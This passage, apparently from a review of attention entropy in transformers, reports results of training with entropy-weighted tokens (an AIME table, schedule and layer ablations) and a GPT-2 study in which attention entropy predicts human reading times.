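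| Tokens used in training | Average of four benchmarks | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 5.8 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 | 8.1 |
| Lowest-entropy 20% | 31.7 | 5.6 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 22.1 | 4.6 |
| All, weighted by entropy in layer 20 | 37.2 | 9.8 |

Training on the highest-entropy tokens alone failed in five of eight runs, often because the responses became very short. The three successful runs averaged 12.3 on AIME, but comparisons using this average are biased in the method's favour because it excludes the failed runs. Li and colleagues therefore treat these runs as a diagnostic, not a competing method. Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but gave worse results than training on randomly selected tokens.

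Weighting all tokens worked better than selecting some. The main schedule emphasises low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later. The reversed schedule averages 36.9, nearly the same as the main schedule, and does better on the three benchmarks other than AIME. These results give little evidence that low-entropy tokens generally need to be emphasised first. Fixed weights averaged 34.3 and 35.8, so changing the emphasis during training may matter more than the order.

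This study has the most thorough controls of the decoder studies. Its position controls, covered earlier, suggest that the pattern reflects more than a token's place in the response. Attention entropy also differs from uncertainty about the next word, and the two had a correlation of only −0.19. Training on the tokens with the most uncertain predictions gave an average of 34.4 without the frequent failures. Selecting tokens by the size of their loss produced yet another pattern.

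Sinks remain a possible explanation, because the entropy includes attention to every visible token. At some low-entropy tokens, most heads may be idle, with their attention on the sink. Researchers could check this by removing the sink's weight, rescaling the remaining weights and seeing whether the same tokens still have the lowest entropy.

The choice of layer had little effect on the average score, which was 37.4 with weights based on layer 8, 37.2 with layer 20 and 37.4 with layer 31. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on a special function of one layer, although scores on individual benchmarks varied more.

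### Predicting human reading times

People take longer to read words with higher surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a word. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tests whether attention entropy in GPT-2, an early decoder, improves reading-time predictions that already use surprisal.

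Attention entropy improved predictions of reading time on held-out data from the Natural Stories Corpus. A one-standard-deviation increase in the entropy predictor corresponded to 6.87 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.56 for surprisal in the same regression. On the Dundee Corpus, entropy did not significantly improve predictions. A second predictor, based on distances between attention patterns, was significant on both corpora, with effects of 6.59 milliseconds on Natural Stories and 1.05 on Dundee.

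The Natural Stories result is impressive because surprisal is a strong competitor, but the failure on Dundee casts doubt on whether entropy captures a general property of reading. Natural Stories participants press a key to reveal each word, while the Dundee data come from eye tracking, so entropy might be related to something specific to key presses.

Such a test must control carefully for word position, because later words have more context, which tends to raise entropy, and people's reading speed can also change over the course of a text. It must also account for attention sinks, because a word can have low entropy in GPT-2 when most heads attend to the first token.

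An encoder version would be awkward, since BERT's attention at each word also covers later words that the reader hasn't reached. Researchers could rerun BERT after every word on only the text read so far, but sentences that stop halfway are rare in BERT's training data, so its entropy might partly reflect the unusual input.
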